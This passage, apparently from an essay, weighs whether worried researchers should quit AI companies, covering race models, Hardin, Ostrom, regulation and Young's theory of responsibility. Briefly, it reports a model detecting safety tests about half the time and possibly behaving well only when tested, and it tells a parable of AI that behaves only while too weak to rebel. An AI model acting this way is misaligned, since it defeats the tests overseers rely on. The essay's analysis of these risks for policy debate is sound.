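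A global pause needs a worried public, politicians who understand the subject and technology to detect cheating. If the pause fails, the outcome depends on whether people inside the leading companies take alignment seriously. Alexander thinks that the pause probably won't happen, and that Plan C worked in a large share of the futures where humanity survives. He therefore wants people to push for the pause while preparing for its failure. If everyone who is worried about alignment quits and the race continues, the people who worried least will make the decisions at the dangerous moment.

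Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10%, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance if it relies on Plan C. Its overall chance of survival is then 54%. If mass departures reduced the chance of survival under Plan C to 40%, they would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to more than 28% to improve the overall chance. If they reduced it only to 49%, raising the chance of a pause by a little over two percentage points would be enough.

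So a lot depends on how much damage departures would do and on how good Plan C is, since someone who thinks the plan almost hopeless has little to lose by undermining it. Alexander accepts this and, by Mowshowitz's account, says that SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least in a race; that racing to build superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that people who quit help to raise awareness and bring a pause closer.

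### Mowshowitz's replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that if a person is helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is to stop, and ideally to tell everyone else to stop too. In his view, she needs a very good reason to carry on, whereas Alexander asks the people who want her to quit to justify themselves.

Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees that a global pause would be best and that, given the uncertainty, people should care what happens if it fails. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that actions which help one plan can hurt the other, but he thinks Alexander applies this too freely to particular actions, many of which help both plans even if they help one more. Teaching politicians about AI, for instance, could help bring about a treaty and also help them respond sensibly if there isn't one.

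Alexander says the correct strategy is to pursue both plans at once. Mowshowitz replies that this is true for the world as a whole, but not obviously for each person or group. A hospital needs both surgeons and anaesthetists, but that doesn't mean every doctor should spend half the day on each job. One researcher can reasonably leave to campaign for a treaty while another stays to work on alignment, and neither has to think the other is making a mistake.

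He takes a similar view of whether SURA would wreck Plan C. He agrees that it would if every worried person followed it, but he isn't sure whether a few more people leaving would be good or bad. He expects the reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. One way they could help is through companies' fear of losing staff. Rob Wiblin observes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies worry their employees will conclude they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people, so a company that has lost a dozen researchers over safety has a reason to treat the next hundred better.

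Alexander thinks SURA depends on four beliefs. Mowshowitz says SURA might still be a good idea even if all four were false, because there are other reasons for it, but he mostly defends them. He is very unsure whether solving alignment in a race is hopeless or quite achievable, and he respects the people who think it is hopeless but isn't fully convinced. He doesn't normally judge acts apart from their consequences, but he agrees that building something that might kill everyone looks rather evil. He also thinks that making models more powerful uses up time, and that people who quit while raising the alarm do get results.

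Alexander also claims that SURA makes even a global pause less likely and now has consensus support among rationalists and effective altruists, the two overlapping communities where much of the early worry about AI developed. Mowshowitz denies that there is a consensus for focusing only on the pause. He thinks his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they look, and he seems right on most of these points.

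The important remaining difference between Mowshowitz and Alexander is whether to judge a call to quit by what happens when one more person follows it or when everyone does. Mowshowitz's test, which considers one more person, is sensible for a single researcher deciding whether to leave, since her departure won't make everyone else go. But someone who publicly tells all worried employees to quit should be prepared for them to do so, and Alexander can fairly ask what would happen then.

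The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected that Alexander had chosen an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and to improving its products. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes training. Nobody has to resign, so the careful people are still in place if the race goes on. This avoids most of the damage Alexander fears from mass departures, though the company may lose some of its lead while it waits.

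Irving also questions whether it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause first. A company that makes such a promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and Irving says companies don't tend to act on evidence like that. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects.

### Whether someone else really will

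The claim that somebody else will fill the post is partly true because people believe it, as with the objectors who take jobs that other objectors would otherwise fill. The same thing happens among companies when each says the technology is coming anyway and points to the others as proof. A forecast that everyone will keep building AI helps make itself true if everyone building AI believes it.

Those who stay can answer that a belief may be self-fulfilling and still be true. A driver may know that a traffic jam consists entirely of cars like hers, but she cannot clear the road by going home. This is a good reply for one researcher. It works less well for the chief executive of a leading company, whose decision to stop would draw the attention of every competitor, or for a hundred researchers who could decide together.

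Alexander himself gave a reason to doubt that replacements are so easy to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, written after the argument over SURA, he says that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are "nearly irreplaceable". He was explaining why they would have bargaining power if they stayed and organised. But if he is right, the researchers most able to win concessions from inside would also slow the company most by leaving.

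Someone who defends staying can argue that slowing one company doesn't necessarily slow the race. If the most careful company loses its best researchers, a less careful one may take the lead and may even hire some of them. This turns an argument about individual researchers into a claim that the right company has to win.

### When every company thinks it is the careful one

Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, attacks the claim on this point. He compares Plan C with an openly domineering plan from an American technology entrepreneur and says the two differ in tone but amount to the same thing. Both rest on the belief Bengio attributed to each American company, that the good guys must build it first and that we are the good guys.

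He supports this with one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which distinguished between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A punch is symmetric because it hurts as much whoever throws it. Logical debate is asymmetric because, in good conditions, it works better for people who are right. Racing ahead is symmetric, since a Chinese company that distrusts American ones can adopt Plan C word for word, and so can an American company that distrusts its neighbour. The plan works only if the company that wins happens to deserve it. Vitalik adds that most serious human conflicts may be between people who each have good grounds for thinking they are right. In that case, he argues, imposing one's own idea of justice on everyone else starts to look much like selfishness.

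Some companies may really be more careful than others, just as one hospital may be safer than another even if both advertise themselves as the safest in town. But patients want to see infection rates, and a company that justifies racing by its own carefulness likewise owes outsiders evidence they can check. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, and in early 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

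In another example, Wiblin reports that Anthropic had quietly been circulating a draft federal law on AI. The draft would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally signed off on a detailed case and proved to a federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The halt would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. If his account is accurate, a company that many people joined in the name of caution was making it harder for a government to stop dangerous training. That would be bad for Plan A and would count against the assumption that careful people make their employer careful.

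A company can decide to join the AI race even if it thinks the danger is serious. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, one commenter points out that the company only needs to believe that it cares more about alignment than its competitors and has better methods. If it thought catastrophe was almost certain whoever won, it should stop, and if it thought there was no danger, it could race without guilt. Between those extremes, it compares the chance of disaster if it wins with the chance if a rival does.

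That comparison leaves out the company's effect on the race. Suppose a rival working alone would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, while the careful company would do so 15% of the time. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 22.5%, provided that competition doesn't change either company's risk. But if competition leaves both less time for testing and adds ten percentage points to each one's risk, the figures become 40% and 25%. The careful company's staff can still truthfully say that it is much safer than its rival, but the average risk is now 32.5%, higher than if the company had never entered.

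Something like this may already have happened. Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares the AI safety world to an imaginary environmental movement that is friendly with oil companies. Alexander notes that safety-minded people kept founding AI companies and leading the investment in them instead of fighting them. When Anthropic raised $580 million, most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists who found its safety pitch convincing. A former climate activist, commenting under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, said that the AI safety community had created the race. The commenter pointed out that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field, and that a professor at Peking University had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States.

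This is suggestive but not conclusive. Google had money and talented researchers before OpenAI existed, and somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot sooner or later. Even if founding a company was a mistake, that doesn't show that its employees should leave now, when the race will go on without them. But OpenAI's history is a poor precedent for anyone who wants to found another careful company.

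### Who profits from the argument

Well-paid people have a motive to believe that someone else would do their work if they left, as Bengio's confession suggested, and they can't observe what would happen if they did. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the alignment community, argues that this encouraged extremely motivated reasoning inside AI companies about what would have happened without their alignment work. Almost any project can also pass as helpful. If speeding up AI now can count as "buying more time for alignment work later", a clever person could probably defend almost any capabilities research.

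Safety work raises the same suspicion. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety work in the companies enables or excuses the next round of scaling without addressing the hard problems of alignment. It says the usual worry, that the company will force a safety researcher to work on capabilities, is misplaced. If so, a researcher could be more careful than any possible replacement and still be careful about the wrong things. The pressure to keep up with rivals may also make her no more careful than the person who would have replaced her.

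One answer to the worry that safety researchers are valuable mainly as cover is that companies would lose little of that cover if the researchers left. Companies already employ many people to stop models from flattering users or gaming their tests, and could easily present this to a politician as alignment research. This defense of staying concedes that the researchers' work makes little difference to how the company looks, and it doesn't establish whether the work makes models safer.

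### What people inside can do

Those who stay can point to things that are hard to do from anywhere else. A commenter under *Selling out to AI companies is bad period* lists several, including blowing the whistle to governments, changing colleagues' views and influencing which uses of its systems a company allows. The commenter doesn't claim these necessarily outweigh the costs. In the same discussion, Elmore asked what the costs were, and said that safety work at these companies had seemed a good idea when the companies were small.

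Another reason for staying is that safety research may need access to the newest systems. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who took Alexander's side over SURA in *Three Points on AI Safety*, holds an extreme version of this view. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash but find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next fault. He thinks AI will be the same, and that a pause for alignment research would achieve little because nobody will find anything deep without contact with the systems.

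Alexander rejects this support. He answers with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he soon learns to behave. The roughly ten thousand demons then plan to copy him and his friends until they have ten million slaves with superhuman strength, and one demon is not at all worried about a revolt. But the slaves' good behaviour so far shows only what they do while they are too weak to rebel. Patching faults as they appear may work for aircraft because, unlike the slaves, they perform the same whether or not anyone is inspecting them.

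Decker's view also gives careful people less reason to stay than it seems to. If alignment is just ordinary capabilities research, as he says, then a safety researcher who stays is helping to build the technology, and she has little reason to do the job rather than leave it to someone else. Alexander's case for staying depends on alignment being a separate task that careful people do better and careless people would skip.

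The forum reader who wanted worried researchers to wait for the right day was told that the time for a pause is now. Both views may be right for some people. A researcher who is waiting for her colleagues to act with her has a plan if she can say what that moment would look like and can afford to lose her job when it comes. Otherwise, every new model will seem like another reason to stay a little longer, since each will be more dangerous than the last and careful work on it will matter more.

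## The view that only rules binding everyone can work

Some people think that only a rule binding everyone can change what happens with a dangerous technology. They think it is a mistake to rely on individual conscience, whether it leads someone to refuse to build the technology or to stay and build it carefully. A researcher may agonise over her job for years and decide well without changing the outcome, because everyone else still has the same incentives.

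### Hardin's case against conscience

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known argument for this view. Hardin, an American ecologist, used the example of a pasture open to every herder. The herds grow until the grass is gone, for the same reason that fishing crews overfish. Suppose somebody asks the herders to limit their herds for the common good. Some do, and the other herders' cows eat the grass this saves. After a few years, most of the animals belong to people who ignored the appeal.

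Hardin's real subject was population growth. He thought that parents who answered an appeal to have fewer children would leave fewer descendants than parents who ignored it, so conscience would gradually disappear from the population. The argument depends on conscience passing from parent to child, through genes or upbringing.

A company can lose its conscientious people much faster. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 researchers are worried about the danger. A public appeal persuades half of them to quit, and the company fills their posts with people who heard the same appeal and applied anyway. The worried share falls from 40% to 20%. Scott Alexander fears mass departures for essentially the same reason. Investors can have a similar effect by moving their money from cautious companies to fast ones.

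Hardin also thought that such appeals send a person two contradictory messages: people will openly call her irresponsible if she doesn't hold back, but privately think her a fool if she stands aside while others help themselves. Some who agree with him add that appeals to conscience, including those aimed at consumers, distract from the laws that would work.

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Governments forbid and punish bank robbery rather than appealing to the robbers' sense of responsibility. Taxes and parking fines are also coercive, and most people grumble about them but support them, because a voluntary system would let the selfish live off the conscientious.

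Hardin has been wrong about population so far. Women worldwide now have, on average, about half as many children as when he wrote, and in most countries the number fell without compulsion because parents came to want smaller families. Coercion is unnecessary if people stop wanting to do the harmful thing. But AI developers still want to be first, and formal models show how much danger that can create even when every developer fears disaster.

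### A race in which everybody fears disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can greatly improve its chances by taking less precaution when μ is small.

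A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because teams knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose also that all n teams take the same level of precaution, s, and one team reduces its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). At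 that level, no team gains by changing its precaution alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum hostility, each team takes a precaution of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. The formula has no term for greed or wickedness. Every team would be better off if all of them took full precautions, because each would win just as often and its AI would always work.

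If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's precaution depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader takes precaution s. The second team can overtake it only by dropping its own precaution to just under s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back instead, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the hostility between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader takes more precaution than that, the second team gains by overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum hostility (e = 1), the leader takes a precaution of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. It might have been more careful if it had known nothing about its rival.

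Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If μ is 10 and hostility is at its maximum, going from two teams to five therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

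The result about knowledge also has exceptions. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Rivals who learn they are far apart may compete less, but those who learn they are close may drop their precautions to win. In any case, trust in an assurance game depends on a rival's intentions, and test scores measure only its capabilities.

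### When players fear disaster more than they value winning

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, whereas Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every player ends up with a working system and that the least restrained system can ruin everyone. The players simultaneously decide how powerful to let their systems be. Some level of power causes a catastrophe, but nobody knows what it is. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for a prize, and more powerful systems have a better chance of winning it. The only disadvantage of restraint is a lower chance of winning.

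Polborn counts a catastrophe as −1, surviving without the prize as 0, and winning as π. A player with π = 0.1 fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans and thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk that, so his π would have been 0. By Polborn's account, he later accepted the risk once calculations put it slightly below three in a million. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

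In any stable outcome of Polborn's game, all the players choose the same level of power. A player below the top level can move up to it without adding danger, because the most powerful system already determines the danger. That level depends on the player who most wants to win. Everyone choosing the maximum is always a stable outcome, since one player's restraint protects nobody if the others show none.

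Even the best equilibrium can be bad. Suppose there are two players, both with π = 0.1, and the danger rises in proportion to power. If a system 10% more powerful than its rival wins 57% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe is about 7%. If it wins 95% of the time, the chance is about 42%, provided the technology can be that dangerous. In the second case each player gets −0.39 on average, but each could have had 0.05 if both had stayed at a safe level. A lone developer would have no reason to take any risk, because it would get the prize anyway.

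These results depend on the players moving once and being unable to punish each other later. Polborn also finds that the worst case is two players. With five, the 42% falls to 32%. This is because a small increase in power is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others it kills.

Polborn reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of participants in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks, and divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. With enough firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative average value for them. In the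 University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This would explain why executives warn about AI while building it and asking for regulation. Whether regulators should encourage mergers depends on which model is more accurate. In the newer model, a firm can slow its competitors without merging, by credibly committing to caution, so binding rules aren't the only thing that helps.

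*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of computing power that each uses for making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under the rule, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

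These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from judgments in an earlier scenario, and Gan adjusted the model so that competing companies would race at the speed he assumed. The difference in effect between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact numbers.

People don't necessarily behave like players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected attitudes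 to risk to predict choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 338 participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it.

This fits the claim that competition matters more than temperament, but the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their choices endanger others.

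### National law and an international agreement

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Soon afterwards, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued for binding rules in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*. He points out that nobody could enforce the pause, so rivals could free-ride on any company that stopped. He wants governments to oversee the research, with powers to fine companies that break the rules, shut down their experiments and, in extreme cases, bring criminal charges.

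National law alone would not bind foreign developers. If the United States regulated its companies, Juvshik says, China and Japan could continue their own programmes. He compares this to climate change, where the Paris Agreement is voluntary and the United Nations can't enforce it. A RAND model of the race between countries also suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. So the policy needs both national laws and an agreement between the states whose companies could break it.

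A national law would still help, because it would ease some of the pressure on companies in that country. It would also give the government something to offer in negotiations with other states, since a government that can't restrain its own companies can hardly promise to do so.

Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares two forms the rules could take. One is a system of checkpoints. When a model becomes dangerously good at something such as hacking, the company has to prove it can control the model before making it more powerful. This delays only the companies that can't pass, but it depends on reliable tests. Rodriguez reports that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, detected about half the time that it was being tested for safety. A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Checkpoints may also come too late, since by then the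 dangerous model exists and somebody could steal it.

The other form is a speed limit, such as a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train one model. It can take effect before anything dangerous exists. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did in early 2025, so regulators would have to keep adjusting the ceiling.

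Rodriguez thinks that the companies can't be left to slow down by themselves, and that doing so will get harder. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI systems were doing all of the rival's research, a month's pause could put the company several months behind.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than either form. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, it may reduce the danger somewhat but doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster.

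### Groups that made their own rules

Hardin wrote as though people who share a resource must either ruin it or submit to coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which they had done better. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about a hundred fishermen at Alanya in Turkey who used to fight over the best spots. They listed the fishing locations and began to assign them by lot each September. From then until January, every boat moved one location east each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. A fisherman who found someone else in his place had good reason to complain, so the system needed few inspectors.

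P2P Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom's Eight Commons Governance Design Principles* sets out the conditions Ostrom found in groups whose arrangements had lasted. The table compares these conditions with those in AI development.

| Ostrom's condition | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, but newcomers can still join. |
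| Rules that suit local conditions | Hardly. The technology changes faster than anyone can test a rule. |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes for the companies, but hardly for the public, which shares the danger. |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Companies have promised audits but can still hide what unreleased models can do. |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | No. Companies have no agreed penalties for racing. |
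| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No. Rivals have no shared body to judge an accusation of cheating. |
| Governments let users organise | Doubtful. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. |
| Local rules fit into larger ones | Barely. Company policies and national laws have few links to any international rule. |

AI development does not fully meet any of the eight. The fishermen also bore most of the damage from a bad system and could try again after a bad season. An AI company could harm everyone, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

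Ostrom's work is therefore a weak argument for leaving AI companies to govern themselves. It is a better argument against assuming that every rule must come from a distant government, since the people who run a system often know best how others will cheat. But the groups she studied still watched each other and punished people who broke the rules, which is close to what Hardin meant by mutual coercion.

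A recent model gives more reason to hope for restraint without government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and both firms are in danger whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, they race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather stay in business than get further ahead.

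In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm that conceals its progress for some months can build a lead before its rival reacts. A law that forced companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do might slow the race even if it set no limit on the pace of development. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's result is a real objection to the claim that only binding rules can work, though it applies only to two firms that both recognise the danger.

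### When a rule does harm

A rule can also slow down work that would have been better done quickly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can follow safety procedures or skip them and work faster. Those who skip them run some chance of a setback that wipes out their gains. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

Suppose skipping the procedures makes development 1.5 times as fast, the prize is close, and a developer who skips them has probability p of losing its gains. If everyone skips them, developers do better overall than if everyone is careful when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means when p is below 33%. But a careless developer also beats a careful one to the whole prize, so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, most developers become careless even though they would all be better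 off if everyone were careful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it is where regulation helps. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, a rule that makes them careful leaves them worse off.

With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows until developers are never careful voluntarily, because at least one team is likely to skip precautions and win. If the prize is a long way off, developers may instead be more careful than is good for them, and regulators would then do better to encourage risk-taking.

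The objection is sound, but the 33% boundary leaves out people who aren't in the race. Suppose a setback also harmed outsiders, and their loss was a hundred times the value of the prize. Including that loss lowers the boundary to about 0.3%. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people will therefore see a dilemma in almost every case, while someone who thinks the worst outcome is a bankrupt company will often conclude that rules do harm. Supporters of binding rules have to estimate the danger, though checkpoints at least let them wait for evidence about a particular model.

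### Is AI moving too fast?

Some people deny that AI is developing faster than is best for society. If they are right, there is no collective action problem, and a law that slowed AI would delay new medicines without any benefit.

They accept that competition speeds up development, but point out that other forces, such as export controls and tariffs, slow it down. A politician who restricts a technology may get the credit at home while people all over the world share the losses. Developers would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they have their own reasons to be careful. And if companies really wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for rules requiring it, which for years they didn't seem to do.

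Sharing the danger isn't enough to make developers careful. The players in Polborn's game suffer the full catastrophe and fear it ten times as much as they value winning, yet they still take large risks because each considers only the danger it adds to what its rivals have already created.

The point about lobbying is a fair test, and the companies have begun to respond differently. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support work on the tools a slowdown would need. But several of the same companies then signed an accord that set no limit on the pace of development, and Rob Wiblin's account of Anthropic's draft law suggests that a company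 can call for restraint while making it hard for a government to impose any. Critics also suspect that established firms want rules to keep out new competitors.

People who deny the problem may be right about much ordinary AI research, but they have a weaker case against a pause once a system becomes very dangerous. A developer who would hate a permanent ban might still want a year or two for testing then, if its rivals would wait too.

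### Who passes the law

Even if all these objections fail, somebody has to get the law passed, and that is a collective action problem too. Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 to each of 200 million citizens and would cost five companies $2 billion each. Its benefits would total $20 billion and its costs $10 billion. But a citizen who gives up a week to campaign for it loses more than $100, so she does better by free-riding, while each company has good reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting it. This is Mancur Olson's problem again, with the citizens as the latent group, and Hardin's phrase "mutually agreed upon" leaves it out.

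Supporters of binding rules can reply that a law needs fewer willing people than voluntary restraint does. Voluntary restraint fails if one capable company refuses, and every company has to keep choosing it. A law needs a majority in a legislature on the day of the vote, and then it binds the companies that opposed it. This advantage is large within one country but smaller between countries, because a treaty doesn't bind a state that refuses to sign.

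Still, a law cannot compel people to bring it about. Rodriguez says the rules will depend on what voters understand and ask for, so voters have to take an interest without being compelled to. Once passed, the law needs inspectors who won't take bribes, a difficulty Hardin acknowledged, and employees who will report a secret training run. Juvshik's proposals include protection for whistleblowers, which would be useless if nobody had a conscience. Some people who accept most of Hardin's argument therefore conclude that the individual's duty is to organise enough people to win a common rule.

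## The view that the individual's duty is to organise others

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, worked out the fullest version of this view in a 2006 article, *Responsibility and Global Justice*, and a posthumous 2011 book, *Responsibility for Justice*. The article is about clothes from sweatshops. A seamstress works very long days for very little money, but nobody in particular decided that she should. The factory owner would lose his contracts if he paid more, the brand's managers expect customers to go elsewhere if prices rise, and the customers want cheap shirts. People in AI companies often describe their industry in much the same way.

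### Responsibility as a duty to change things

Courts, and most people in everyday life, use what Young calls the liability model. They look for the person whose action caused a harm, ask whether she acted knowingly and freely, and punish her or make her pay compensation. Blaming her usually absolves everyone else. Young thought this model was right for theft or fraud but worked badly for harms caused by thousands of people following accepted rules.

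For those cases Young proposed a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. Holding one person responsible doesn't absolve the others. The model is mainly about what people should do next. The ordinary rules of business, which the liability model takes for granted, are also open to question. Because nobody can change a structure alone, people can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. An engineer who quietly resigns may be blameless, but on Young's account she is still responsible for working with others to change the structure.

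Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, objected to Young's reluctance to blame people who do nothing. Young worried that blame makes people defensive and leads them to look for excuses. Nussbaum replied that someone who ignores a duty to help for years is to blame for ignoring it. This seems right, and the model can accommodate it. The engineer would deserve blame for failing to organise, but not for everything her industry does.

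Young meant her model of responsibility to supplement liability, and both are needed for AI. Millions of people help to keep sweatshops going, but a handful of executives decide when to train the next frontier model, so those executives can't blame a social structure as easily as a shopper can.

### How much each person should do

Young offered four considerations to help people work out their share of responsibility. Power is how much influence someone has over the process. Privilege is how much she benefits from it, and people who benefit can usually give something up without much hardship. Interest is how much she would gain from changing it, so even victims have a responsibility. Collective ability is whether she belongs to a group that could already act together. The table applies these considerations to three people.

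| | Senior AI researcher | Junior engineer | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High. Executives want to keep her, and rivals would hire her. | Low alone. | Very low. She is one customer among millions. |
| Privilege | Very high pay, and shares. | Good pay, but perhaps debts or a visa that depends on the job. | Some convenience. |
| Interest | Mixed. She shares the danger, but her shares gain from speed. | Strong. AI may also take over her work first. | Strong, with no shares to lose. |
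| Collective ability | High. She knows her counterparts at other companies. | High once colleagues start to organise. | Depends on whether she belongs to a union, a church or a campaign. |

The senior researcher should therefore start organising. If she calls a meeting, people will come, and she can afford to lose the job if it goes badly. The junior engineer should join and bring colleagues, but she has less of a duty to be the first to put her name down. The user can press for a law through a group she already belongs to, which will probably achieve more than worrying about each question she types into a chatbot.

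Young doesn't say how much organising is enough, and a capabilities researcher could exploit this by going to one meeting a month and spending the rest of her time making models more powerful. The social connection model doesn't excuse that. If Christopher Kutz is right about complicity, she still has to answer for the work itself.

### Alexander's case for a union

Scott Alexander gave the practical version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, after the dispute over whether worried employees should quit. His proposal is for those who stay, and it relies on their being hard to replace. He argues that if a dozen top AI researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. Starbucks employees, by contrast, need every protection the law offers because the company can find new baristas.

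Employees of AI companies wouldn't need an official union to organise. The National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on organising at work, protects "concerted activity", which in Alexander's loose summary means two or more workers doing anything like labour activism. Companies can't legally fire them for belonging to the group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions. An official union can also force the company to bargain, but it needs a majority in a secret ballot and has less freedom to campaign on wider issues, so Alexander doesn't expect these employees to form one.

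The protection covers many safety demands that are also workplace issues, such as outside audits, the size of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. It also covers demands about the automation of AI research, which threatens the researchers' own jobs. Those demands could attract colleagues who have never worried about human extinction. But a strike over a purely political demand isn't protected. The law counts a general disaster only if it would hurt the workplace more than everything else, so the damage that the end of the world would do to working conditions doesn't qualify.

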